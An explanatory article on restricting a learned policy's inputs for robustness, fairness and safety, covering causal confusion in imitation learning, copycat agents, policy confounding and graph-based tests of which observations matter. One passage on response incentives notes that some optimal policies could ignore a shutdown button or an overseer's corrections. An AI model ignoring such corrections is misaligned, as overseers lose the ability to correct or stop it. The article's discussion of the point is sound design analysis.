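# Choosing which observed variables a learned policy may use, for robustness, fairness and safety

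## What does it mean to restrict the inputs of a policy?

A policy is a rule that takes observations and returns an action. Self-driving cars, banks' credit-scoring models and the software that picks posts for a social media feed all use policies. Engineers now usually learn these rules from data, and a learning algorithm tends to use any observation that helps it fit that data. An input restriction limits this by requiring the policy's actions to depend only on variables that the designers choose from those it could observe.

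One reason to restrict a policy's inputs is robustness, because an input can mislead the policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to copy a human driver from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the car learns to brake only when the light is on. The same network drives well when it is trained with the dashboard blacked out.

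Fairness is a different reason to restrict inputs, since a forbidden input may predict well. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) summarises, makes it unlawful for creditors to discriminate on grounds that include sex, race, religion and age. The rule that implements the Act restricts inputs directly. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the US consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), forbids a lender to consider an applicant's sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where other law permits or requires it.

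Designers may also withhold information for safety, when a policy could use it to meet its objective in a harmful way. A recommender system would probably earn more clicks if it knew a user's emotional weak points, such as what makes them anxious or when they feel lonely. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar case, in which designers want posts that suit each user's interests but don't want the system to show people polarising content to make their clicks easier to predict. Withholding the emotional signals is one way to pursue a goal like that.

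### Retained sets and masks

An observation is a list of n variables, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a policy π assigns probability π(a | x) to each action a. A restricted policy uses only a subset S of the variables, called the retained set. It has the form π(a | x_S), where x_S contains the values of the variables in S, so two observations with the same values on S always get the same action probabilities, however much they differ elsewhere. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses Π^S for the set of all such policies, which is a subset of the set Π of all policies.

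Each of the n observed variables is either kept or dropped, so there are 2ⁿ possible retained sets. A mask records the choice as a list of n ones and zeros. De Haan and colleagues multiply the observation by the mask, entry by entry, and give the network both the product and the mask. From the product alone, the network could not distinguish a variable that equals zero from one that the mask has switched off. With both inputs, one network can represent all 2ⁿ restricted policies. When they compressed frames of the video game Pong into 30 numbers, there were more than a billion possible masks.

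A policy that acts several times needs a retained set of variables for each decision. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a doctor who treats alcohol dependence in two stages. The doctor might base the second treatment on the patient's initial condition, the first treatment and the response to it, or on only the response. A doctor who sees all three can still follow any policy that uses only the response, by ignoring the other two.

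Restricting a policy's inputs limits which variables it computes its actions from, but those actions can still be statistically related to the variables left out. In an admissions example from Everitt and colleagues, race affects which high school a student attended, and a model predicts university grades from the high school. The predictions can therefore vary with race even though race is not an input.

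The idea of restricting a policy's inputs has no single origin. Decision analysts invented the influence diagram in the mid-1970s, and Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, credit it with replacing awkward decision trees with one picture that includes the informational structure of a decision. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, marks something the decision-maker knows when choosing. Ronald Howard had already defined the value of such information in 1966, so analysts could both diagram an input and put a value on it. Lending law came to restrict inputs separately, through the Federal Reserve Board's Regulation B. Driving researchers found by accident that restriction can help. De Haan and colleagues collect several systems that imitated drivers and did worse when given their own history. In one simulated test, by Wang and colleagues, a policy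 with no record of the car's past positions had about half as many collisions as a policy with one.

### Causal graphs, confounders and interventions

Much of the theory of choosing inputs uses causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no loops. A three-variable graph for the braking car is pedestrian → braking → light. Restricting a policy means erasing every arrow into its action from a variable outside the retained set.

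A confounder is a common cause of two variables. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. The patient's health affects both the treatment and the outcome, so treatment and outcome correlate even if the treatment does nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the doctor sees 100 mild cases and 100 severe ones, and gives an expensive drug to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones. But in the doctor's records, 50% of the treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of the untreated, so the drug looks harmful.

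An intervention sets a variable directly, regardless of what normally determines it. If all 200 patients are given the drug, 65% recover, compared with 55% if none are. In the usual notation, p(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among patients who happened to get the drug, which is 50%, while p(recovery | do(drug)) is the rate if everyone gets it, which is 65%. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrow from severity to treatment and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

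The same test applies to the dashboard light. If an experimenter switched the light on by hand, an expert driver would not brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* treats the light as an effect of braking, whereas *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats a road hazard as a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the light. The graphs differ, but neither has an arrow from the light to the expert's braking.

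The last tool needed is d-separation, a way to work out from a graph which variables carry information about which others. It is based on three small patterns.

- In a chain, such as pedestrian → braking → light, information passes from end to end until someone learns the middle variable. A person who already knows whether the driver braked gets no further news about the pedestrian from the light.
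- In a fork, such as treatment ← severity → recovery, the ends correlate until someone learns the middle. Among equally ill patients, a drug with no effect would tell us nothing about who recovers.
- A collider, such as rain → slippery pavement ← sprinkler, behaves the other way round. If the sprinkler runs on a timer, rain and sprinkler are unrelated. But once we know that the pavement is slippery, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain much more likely.

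A set Z of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has nothing downstream of it in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every probability distribution compatible with the graph. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one compatible distribution, though perhaps not in the real one. A graph alone can therefore show that an input is redundant, but not that it is useful.

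### How a policy learns, and what changes afterwards

We compare policies by their value V(π), which is the expected reward, E[R], when the situations come from some distribution and π chooses the actions. The reward might be loans repaid, patients recovered or clicks.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high value. In online learning, the learner tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In off-policy learning, it works from records of what another decision-maker did, and confounders such as the severity of an illness bias what it learns.

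In imitation learning, the learner tries to reproduce an expert's actions using recordings of what the expert observed and did, without needing a reward. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction of the expert's actions from the expert's observations.

All of these methods can suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a policy is trained and those in which it is used. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a small example with two observed variables and a hidden one. The hidden variable raises the reward of one action and lowers that of the other. In the training environment, the first observed variable rises with the hidden one, so a learner has good reason to use it to choose actions. In the test environment, the first variable falls as the hidden one rises, so the same policy tends to pick the wrong action. A policy that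 uses only the second observed variable avoids this problem.

An imitator can cause a distribution shift through its own actions. The expert's actions determined which situations appeared in the training data, but once the imitator is acting, its small errors can lead to situations that the expert never got into.

### Ways to restrict, and what is not a restriction

"The policy doesn't use variable X" can describe several different arrangements, and they come with different guarantees.

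The strictest way to keep a variable out of a policy's decisions is never to give it to the policy. Engineers can delete the variable, fix its mask entry at zero, or replace it with random noise. The policy then has no direct access to the variable's value, whatever happens in training. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a small network to a large robot model whose weights stay fixed. The small network learns a correction from moments when a human operator takes over, and its training target is the operator's action minus the action the large model intended. Guo and colleagues leave the intended action out of the small network's inputs because they prove that, if the network can represent any function of its inputs, including it makes the task equivalent to learning the operator's entire action from scratch. The network can cancel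 the subtracted term by copying its input. The intended action remains in the training data, since every target is computed from it.

A looser restriction gives the policy the variable but trains it to work without it. One technique is dropout, which blanks out inputs at random during training. ChauffeurNet, a driving system, applied it to inputs that might reveal the car's past actions. After training, the policy receives every input and can still respond to the variable. De Haan and colleagues tested dropout on three Atari games in which the screen displayed the player's previous action, and it improved on plain imitation in only one. This kind of training only discourages the policy from relying on the variable, so one has to measure how much it still does.

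Designers can also leave the variable out of the training data, but this can produce a worse policy than only withholding it from the decision. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, point out that fairness may require a policy to depend only on certain variables, such as test scores or income, even when others have been observed. The learner can still use those others to estimate what each action does. If the policy for the 200 patients may not consider severity, a learner whose records include it can still compare patients of similar severity, find that the drug adds ten points in both groups, and recommend it for everyone. A learner whose records omit severity has only the overall rates, 50% with the drug and 70% without, so its policy obeys the same restriction but recommends the drug for no one.

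Some arrangements fall in between. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) first estimates a score for each possible treatment, then transforms the policy's input variables to meet a fairness constraint, and finally learns the policy. The CFPB rules also mix approaches. They prohibit some information altogether or allow its use only for a lender's self-test, which affects the data a lender can hold. They also let a statistically sound credit-scoring system use age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. That provision keeps age in the retained set but limits how the score may respond to it.

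Restricting a policy's inputs is different from changing its objective. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a decision problem by its environment, its policy space (what the agent can control and what it can observe when it acts) and its reward function. An input restriction changes the policy space. Rewarding a recommender for user satisfaction instead of clicks changes the reward function but not the inputs. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2023) starts from a policy that has access to a person's sensitive attributes and maximises its value with no special regard for them, which in many situations leads to discrimination. One remedy is to remove the sensitive attribute from the inputs. Another is to keep it and subtract a penalty from the reward when approval rates for men and women differ. A policy may do better on this penalised reward if it can observe the applicant's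 sex.

The distinction matters because of a simple inequality. Every restricted policy is also an unrestricted one, so the best value available within Π^S can never exceed the best value within Π:

max V(π) over Π^S ≤ max V(π) over Π.

If the distribution is fixed, data is unlimited and the reward captures everything the designers care about, removing an input cannot improve the policy and may make it worse. Anyone who argues for removing an input must therefore identify which of these conditions fails.

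## Why can a policy that sees more do worse?

In a fixed environment, the best policy that sees an extra input does at least as well as the best policy that doesn't, because it can ignore the input. But training finds a policy that scores well on the training data, which isn't always the best one.

A policy can score well in training but do badly in use if the distribution shifts or the training data is too scarce. Suppose an imitator has only ten recorded decisions to brake or not, plus 1,000 irrelevant inputs that are each on or off at random. Each input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten decisions, so on average about one will appear to predict braking perfectly. The training signal may also reward something other than what the designers want. Behavioural cloning has this problem by design, because it counts disagreements with the expert and not crashes.

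### The brake light, step by step

Suppose a recorded drive lasts 100 steps. A pedestrian appears at step 50 and stays in the road, and the expert brakes from then on. The policy observes the dashboard before choosing each action, so the dashboard's brake light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step. The light therefore comes on at step 51.

The rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the expert only at step 50, so its error rate is 1%. It would have the same error rate on new recordings of the same kind, so testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal how the rule fails when it controls the car. The light is off at the start, so the car doesn't brake, which keeps the light off. The car never brakes, so the rule is wrong at all 51 steps from step 50 to the end.

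The sensible rule is "brake if there is a pedestrian". With a perfect pedestrian detector, this rule makes no errors, so training would select it. But if the detector is wrong at random 5% of the time, the rule makes about five errors on the recording, compared with one for the light rule. Training therefore selects the light rule, even though on the road it would make 51 errors and the pedestrian rule would still make only about five.

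A policy that sees both the light and the detector can ignore the detector when it matters. In an average recording, the detector reports a pedestrian while the light is off 2.45 times by mistake in the first 49 steps, and 0.95 times at step 50, when the pedestrian is really there. The expert brakes in only 28% of these moments, so a policy that picks the expert's most likely action keeps driving. More recordings would only make the 28% estimate more precise, but removing the light from the inputs solves the problem.

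The failure comes from two problems rather than from scarce data. The training signal gives the one step that matters the same weight as every other step, and the light no longer depends on the pedestrian once the expert isn't driving.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) generalise this comparison in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They call a moment when the expert's earlier actions don't predict the next one a "changepoint". Training favours copying the previous action if changepoints make up a smaller share of the data than the error rate of the policy that would earn the most reward. In the braking example, changepoints make up 1% of the data and the detector's error rate is 5%. If the same drive were split into 1,000 steps, the light's error rate would fall to 0.1% and the detector's would stay at 5%, so training would favour the light even more. Wen and colleagues say that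 their argument isn't fully rigorous, since a third policy could beat copying on both reward and training error.

### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, or causal confusion. In their causal graph, the previous observation and action together are a confounder that influences everything in the current observation, so even variables the expert ignores can correlate with the expert's next action. Those correlations can change once the imitator chooses the actions, while the expert's reasons for acting stay the same.

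To test this, they used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two imitators with identical networks on the same demonstrations. One also saw the expert's previous action, as an extra number in its observations or, in the Atari games, as a symbol drawn on the screen. For the other, they replaced the extra number with random noise or left the screen unchanged.

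Both imitators predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. The reward of the imitator that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The imitator that saw it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action had the lower held-out error but played worse, so choosing between the two by held-out error would have selected the worse player.

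Measuring how well each input predicts the expert's next action wouldn't have helped much either. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, while the two variables that drove the expert's choice carried 0.71 and 0.38 bits.

De Haan and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which lets the imitator act during training and pushes it to behave like the expert. The extra input did not significantly change this method's learning curve. That fits their explanation, because the imitator already meets the consequences of its own actions during training. But the method needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, while their own search for the right mask needed only tens.

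### Driving with a record of the past

The researchers had added the misleading input to these tasks themselves. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues used 2.5 million frames to train policies to imitate the navigation system in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. These policies see the view from the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the plan also show the car's own recent path.

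They then tested each policy ten times at each of eight new locations. If the car was stuck for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's actions on held-out data, so lower is better.

| Overhead plan | Car's past path | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
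|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at top | Hidden | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel at top | Shown | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at top | Hidden | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at top | Shown | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows. With the past path, the policy predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far between interventions and needed more than twice as many. The results varied a lot between runs (the 6.49 collisions have a standard deviation of 5.72), so it matters that the same pattern appears with north at the top.

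De Haan and colleagues treat these results as strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues explain them more broadly, saying that behavioural cloning tends to overfit to the situations the expert gets into. Another of their results supports this broader view. Adding a coarse road map to the plan also raised interventions, from 1.30 to 2.99 per 100 metres, and didn't improve perplexity. A road map doesn't show what the driver just did, so copying the driver's recent actions is unlikely to explain the increase.

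### Copycats

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the most common form of causal confusion, in which the imitator predicts the expert's previous action instead of the next one. They named this the copycat problem and argued that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can easily infer past actions from what it observes. Two successive observations can be enough to reveal the previous action, even if it isn't included in the input.

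They tested this on six simulated robots, with imitators that saw only the joint positions at the last two steps. If an imitator is a copycat, its actions should be easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's are. This was true for all six robots, and for Hopper the imitator's prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. Imitators whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, also tended to get less reward. Some imitators trained on HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

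The same experiments showed that an input can help a policy and hold it back at the same time. In five of the six tasks, the imitator did better with two observations than with one. On the walking robot Walker2d, the second observation raised the reward from 363 to 592, but the expert earned 2,428. When Wen and colleagues trained the network to discard surplus information about the previous action and compress the rest, the reward rose to 1,296. An engineer who compared only the policies with and without history would have kept the history without noticing that it also held the policy back.

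In a 2021 study, Wen and colleagues found that whether seeing earlier camera frames helps a policy depends on its other inputs. In the driving simulator CARLA, an imitator that saw one frame and the car's speed completed 42.7% of test drives, while one that also saw earlier frames completed 33.0%. When the researchers withheld the speed from both, the single-frame imitator completed 9.2% and the one with earlier frames completed 25.7%, because earlier frames were then the only way to tell how fast the car was going.

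*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a driving example in which the expert brakes on seeing a pedestrian. The copycat policy usually brakes late or not at all, even though its training and validation errors are both low.

### Is copying the whole explanation?

Copying the previous action is probably not the only reason a policy that sees more can do worse. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) again finds that robot policies with access to history can fit the data better but perform worse. It suggests copying as one possible reason. Another is that a policy with more inputs has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar, even if none of those inputs reveals the previous action.

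*MOON* (2026) provides evidence for the second reason. It studies agents that follow written directions through a visual environment and keep a visual history, which becomes harmful after they take a wrong turn. Most of the harm remained when *MOON* replaced the history with equally long sequences of noise or copies of the current frame, neither of which contains a past action to copy.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, also emphasize unfamiliar histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can cover only a tiny share of them. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password and must remember how many buttons it has pressed. They explicitly trained the network to keep count, which should have helped if the only problem was that it had learned the wrong feature. It counted better on new recordings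 of the expert, but on the robot's own attempts its counting accuracy dropped from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If copying is the problem, removing traces of the previous action should help, as it did for Walker2d. If unfamiliar histories are the problem, designers need either more varied demonstrations or a shorter summary of the past. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that enough demonstrations closed the gap on one real robot task, but in the braking example, more recordings of the same kind would not help. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that rejected the causal explanation in favour of covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, and they consider the problem unsolved under either explanation.

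But seeing history doesn't always make a policy repeat itself more. *Read More, Think More* (2026) tested language models that operate websites, with either no history, the last four steps or the last nine. History raised the success rate for most models and tended to reduce how often they repeated their previous action. The results probably differ from those for behavioural clones because these general-purpose models use history to keep track of a task, whereas a clone learns from recordings in which repeating the last action is nearly always right.

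### How a policy's own habits can mislead it

Reinforcement learning avoids one of the problems with imitation, because it trains on reward instead of agreement with an expert, but it is still vulnerable to distribution shift. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) describes an agent that pulls a lever to open a door and sees a light that comes on when the door is open. The reward depends on the door, not the light. In a simple simulation of this kind, two standard agents each earned about 18.6 per episode. A third agent, which had learned the causal graph, earned only slightly more, about 19. When the researchers fixed the light's value at zero, as if it had broken, the standard agents earned 17.6 and 17.0, while the third still earned about 19. When they reversed the light's meaning, the standard agents earned 9.6 and 1.3.

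In that example, the misleading correlation was part of the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create one through its own behaviour, which they call policy confounding. In their main example, an agent at the start of a maze sees a signal whose colour, green or purple, indicates which of two goals is the right one. The agent earns +1 at the right goal and −1 at the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. The signal disappears after the first step, but the agent can remember it.

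At first, the agent has to remember the signal. But once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time, because its location gives it the same information. Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a maze with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. Agents that had learned to rely on their location could no longer choose the right goal.

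The definition of policy confounding uses the do-notation for interventions. Let Φ(s) be the variables that the agent uses to represent its situation s. Policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

where R^π is the reward, or if the same is true of the probabilities of what happens next. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns +1. If someone put the agent at the green goal, it would earn +1 or −1 depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy's habits let it manage with fewer variables than the task requires in general, the policy has confounded the smaller set.

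They use two other small grid worlds. In one, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, but it can't see whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it can assume it has the key whenever it is near the door. In testing it starts near the door without the key. In the other world, the agent can see everything it needs, including which row it is in. Its usual route never visits the bottom row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in. Then a diversion forces it into the bottom row.

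Suau and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO learns only from the current policy's behavior. In all three worlds, the PPO agent's reward in the altered version rose at first and then fell as the agent settled into a route. DQN also learns from a store of older experiences, gathered while the agent was still trying different routes, and it performed optimally in both versions. But when they cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN also got worse on the icy maze.

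More varied behaviour helped. DQN coped with the small replay buffer if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time, and PPO coped with the ice if random actions replaced 20% of its choices in training. Random actions weren't enough in the key world. These are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding happens in realistic ones.

Policy confounding is a particular danger for anyone deciding which inputs to remove. The signal in the maze is essential, but it looks redundant in data from a fully trained agent, because the agent's location always gives the same information. An engineer who relied on that data might remove the signal and leave the agent without the input it needs when something goes wrong.

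Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, show that which signal a learner prefers can depend on how the agent collecting the data behaves. In one of their examples, a learner can predict reward from a true signal that is wrong with probability p, or from a clean signal that fails only in one rarely visited state. The clean signal predicts reward better in the collected data whenever the agent reaches that state with probability below p. Reaching it takes a series of n correct moves, so an agent acting at random succeeds roughly once in 2ⁿ attempts. If n is ten, that is about one attempt in a thousand, and the clean signal looks better than a true signal with 5% noise. If the agent makes those ten moves deliberately, the true signal predicts reward better.

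## If the causal graph is known, which inputs matter to the best policy?

In the icy maze, the agent's habits made an essential signal look redundant in the data. A causal graph avoids this mistake because it includes every route by which a variable could carry information about the outcome, even routes that one agent's behaviour hides. With the right graph, one can therefore identify some useless inputs without collecting any data. The theory covers the best possible policy in a fixed environment, not whether training would find it.

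### Material observations

An observation is material if removing it lowers the best value that any policy can achieve. In the notation for retained sets, X is material within S if

max V(π) over Π^(S∖{X}) < max V(π) over Π^S,

where S∖{X} is S without X. The gap between the two sides is the value of information of X. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, illustrate it with a coin flip. A decision-maker who sees the coin and earns 1 for naming the right side can always earn 1. Without seeing the coin, no policy earns more than 0.5 on average, so the value of information is 0.5.

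Calculating this value requires all the probabilities, but there is a simpler test that uses only the graph. Let D be the decision and U the parts of the reward that D can affect, which this literature calls utilities. An observation X is nonrequisite if

X is d-separated from U, given D and all the other observations.

Each input is either requisite or nonrequisite. Given the action and the other inputs, a nonrequisite input provides no further information about the reward, so a policy can ignore it without losing expected reward.

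Suppose a doctor reads a printed lab report and decides whether to treat a patient. A disease affects both the test result and the patient's outcome, and the test result sets the colour of the ink, red for positive and black for negative:

colour ← test result ← disease → outcome ← treatment.

If the doctor sees the result, it blocks the path from the colour through the disease to the outcome. Knowing the treatment blocks the other path, colour → treatment → outcome, so the colour is nonrequisite. But if the hospital withholds the result, nothing blocks the path through the disease, and the colour becomes requisite.

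Suppose half the patients are ill, the test is right 90% of the time and the printer uses the right ink 90% of the time. The right decision is to treat only the patients who are ill.

| What the doctor sees | Right decisions under the best policy |
|---|---|
| Result and colour | 90% |
| Result only | 90% |
| Colour only | 82% |
| Neither | 50% |

Removing the colour does not reduce performance, and removing the result reduces it by 8 percentage points, but removing both reduces it by 40. If the printer were perfect, removing either one alone would have no effect, and removing both would still reduce performance by 40 points. In that case, an engineer who tested each input by removing it on its own would conclude that neither mattered.

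Removing one input can also make another useless. Suppose a lab instrument has an error that varies from day to day, and the doctor knows today's error. The graph is error → reading ← disease → outcome. The error alone gives no information about the patient, but the doctor can use it to correct the reading. If the hospital withholds the reading, the error becomes nonrequisite.

Designers therefore have to judge inputs as sets. The graph test does this well for a single decision. It keeps the test result even when the printer is perfect, because the same graph could also describe an imperfect printer. Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy uses none of the nonrequisite inputs, so a designer can remove all of them together without lowering the best achievable value.

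Removing inputs also makes the search for a policy easier. If the action and all inputs are yes-or-no, there are 256 deterministic policies with three inputs but only 16 with two.

### How much the test proves

Earlier researchers had proved that the test is sound, which means that every input it rules out is worthless in every environment that fits the graph. For single decisions, Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof that the test is also complete. Every input that passes has value in at least one environment that fits the graph, so no other test based on the graph alone could rule out more.

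Completeness needed its own proof because an input can be informative and still have no value. Suppose the doctor also hears the opinion of a nurse who has seen the patient but not the test result, and who is right 80% of the time. If the test is positive and the nurse disagrees, the probability of illness falls from 90% to about 69%. Treating the patient is still the better choice, so the opinion never changes the doctor's decision. If the nurse were right 95% of the time, the graph would be the same, but the doctor should follow the nurse whenever the nurse and the test disagree, and the opinion would be worth 5 percentage points.

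The proof constructs an environment in which the best policy needs the input X. If X is requisite, an open path connects it to a utility, and a directed path leads from the decision to that utility. In the simplest case, the proof puts a coin flip on the open path, copies the result to both X and the utility, and sets the utility to 1 if the action matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Using X then raises the highest achievable expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

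In the proof for open paths that contain colliders, each collider shows only whether the two random bits on either side of it differ. A policy that sees X and all the colliders can work along the path to recover the bit it must match. Without X, the colliders don't help, and the policy can only guess.

### Response incentives

The doctor doesn't see the disease directly, but it changes the test result, which changes the treatment. Everitt and colleagues say a policy responds to a variable if setting that variable by hand would change the action in at least one situation. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

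The test for a response incentive starts by deleting every arrow into the decision from a nonrequisite observation, which leaves a graph called the minimal reduction. A variable can have a response incentive only if a directed path leads from it to the decision in the minimal reduction. The test is also complete, meaning that if such a path exists, some environment that fits the graph gives the variable a response incentive.

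In the lab example, the minimal reduction no longer has the arrow from colour to treatment, so the colour can't have a response incentive. The disease can, because the path disease → test result → treatment remains.

A response incentive is different from value of information. Suppose a person's job affects the level of lead in their blood, which affects their health, and a doctor chooses a treatment after measuring the lead exactly. Once the doctor knows the lead level, knowing the job adds nothing. But a different job would have meant a different lead level and perhaps a different treatment, so the job can have a response incentive. If the doctor can't see the lead level, knowing the job would help, but the job can no longer affect the treatment. Everitt and colleagues' grade-prediction example has the same structure, with race in place of the job and high school in place of the lead level.

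If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to it, but others may. If the printer is perfect, a policy that reads the colour instead of the result is also optimal, and training might well produce it. That policy would fail as soon as the hospital changed its ink. This is a good reason to remove nonrequisite inputs.

Designers want a system to keep responding to some inputs. Everitt and colleagues mention a shutdown button, which an AI system should have an incentive to respond to. Carey and colleagues make a similar point about a human overseer's corrections. If no path leads from a correction to the decision through a material observation, some optimal policies ignore the correction. Before removing an input, designers should check that it isn't the only route by which an instruction they care about reaches the policy.

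### Choosing what to control as well

The test so far applies to a fixed set of controlled variables. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, let this set vary too. A mixed policy scope lists the variables an agent will control and, for each one, the variables the agent may observe when setting it. Variables the agent does not control keep their natural causes. An ordinary input restriction shortens only the lists of observed variables.

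Lee and Bareinboim's main example uses abstract binary variables, but it can be told as a hospital story. Half the patients are hardy and recover whatever happens. The others recover only if they get the right one of two doses. A technician sets a machine according to whether the patient is hardy, and gets it wrong 20% of the time. A nurse notices something about each patient that nobody records, and picks the right dose exactly when the machine setting is right.

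If the agent does nothing, 90% of patients recover. The other 10% don't, because they aren't hardy and their machine is set wrong. If the agent knows which patients are hardy and takes over the machine, it can always set the machine correctly, and everyone recovers. But if it takes over both the machine and the dose, it gets the dose right only half the time, because it doesn't know what the nurse noticed, and more data wouldn't help. Only 75% of patients then recover, fewer than if the agent had done nothing.

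The harm here comes from the control, though Lee and Bareinboim describe this as a warning to agents that control and observe everything they can. An extra observation can't lower the best achievable value if the list of controlled variables stays the same, by the inequality for restricted policies. The agent loses because it overrides the nurse's choice, which carried hidden information. If it could see the dose the nurse was about to give, it could work out the right dose and save everyone while still controlling both variables.

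The loss also requires a hidden cause, here whatever the nurse notices. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) studies agents that may set a limited number of variables. It proves that if there are no hidden variables, at least one best action sets as many variables as the limit allows.

Lee and Bareinboim also give a theorem for finding redundant parts of a scope. A scope has no redundant parts if and only if it meets two conditions:

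- every controlled variable has a directed path to the reward;
- for each controlled variable, no observation is d-separated from the reward by the other observations, in the graph with that controlled variable deleted.

The agent that controls both the machine and the dose chooses the dose using the patient's type and the machine setting. Once the agent knows the type, the setting adds no information about recovery, so the agent can ignore it. Because the nurse no longer chooses the dose, the machine then has no causal path to recovery, and the agent can stop controlling it too. The agent now just chooses the dose based on the patient's type, and still only 75% of patients recover.

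The agent has 15 possible scopes in this example. It can leave the machine alone, or set it with or without using the patient's type. It can leave the dose alone, or choose it using the type, the machine setting, both or neither. By the theorem, only seven of these scopes have no redundant parts. Lee and Bareinboim show that five of the seven can never beat the better of the other two. Those two are controlling only the machine and controlling only the dose, in each case using the patient's type.

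The graph doesn't determine which of these two is better. Bareinboim and colleagues show why in a smaller example with two controllable variables. Under one reward formula, the agent can get a reward of 1 by controlling only the earlier variable and 0.5 by controlling only the later one. Under another formula that fits the same graph, it can still get 1 with the earlier variable but 1.5 with the later one.

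Lee and Bareinboim also simulated four learning agents in a different environment with the same graph. The agent that controlled and observed everything never found an optimal policy in 10,000 steps. The agent that tried all 15 scopes found one, but for about the first 2,000 steps it was almost as inefficient as the first. The other two agents, which tried only seven and two scopes, learned faster.

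### Several decisions in sequence

When there are several decisions, a later one can make up for what an earlier one missed. Suppose a first doctor's choice affects the patient only through a second doctor, and both can read the test result. If the first doctor ignores the result, the second can still use it. To prove that an input matters to the first decision, one must find an environment in which the second decision can't compensate.

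van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, found a way to do this. In their construction, there are two hidden random bits, and the first decision determines which of them the second decision-maker sees. The second decision-maker earns a point for correctly reporting a bit and its position, so the only safe choice is to report the bit it saw. There is another point if the reported position matches X. The two can be sure of both points only if the first decision-maker sees X and uses it to choose the position.

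Van Merwijk and colleagues used this technique to prove the first complete test for graphs with several decisions. The test deletes nonrequisite links into decisions one at a time and rechecks the remaining links after each deletion, because deleting one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. An observation has value for a decision in some environment that fits the graph if and only if its link to that decision remains.

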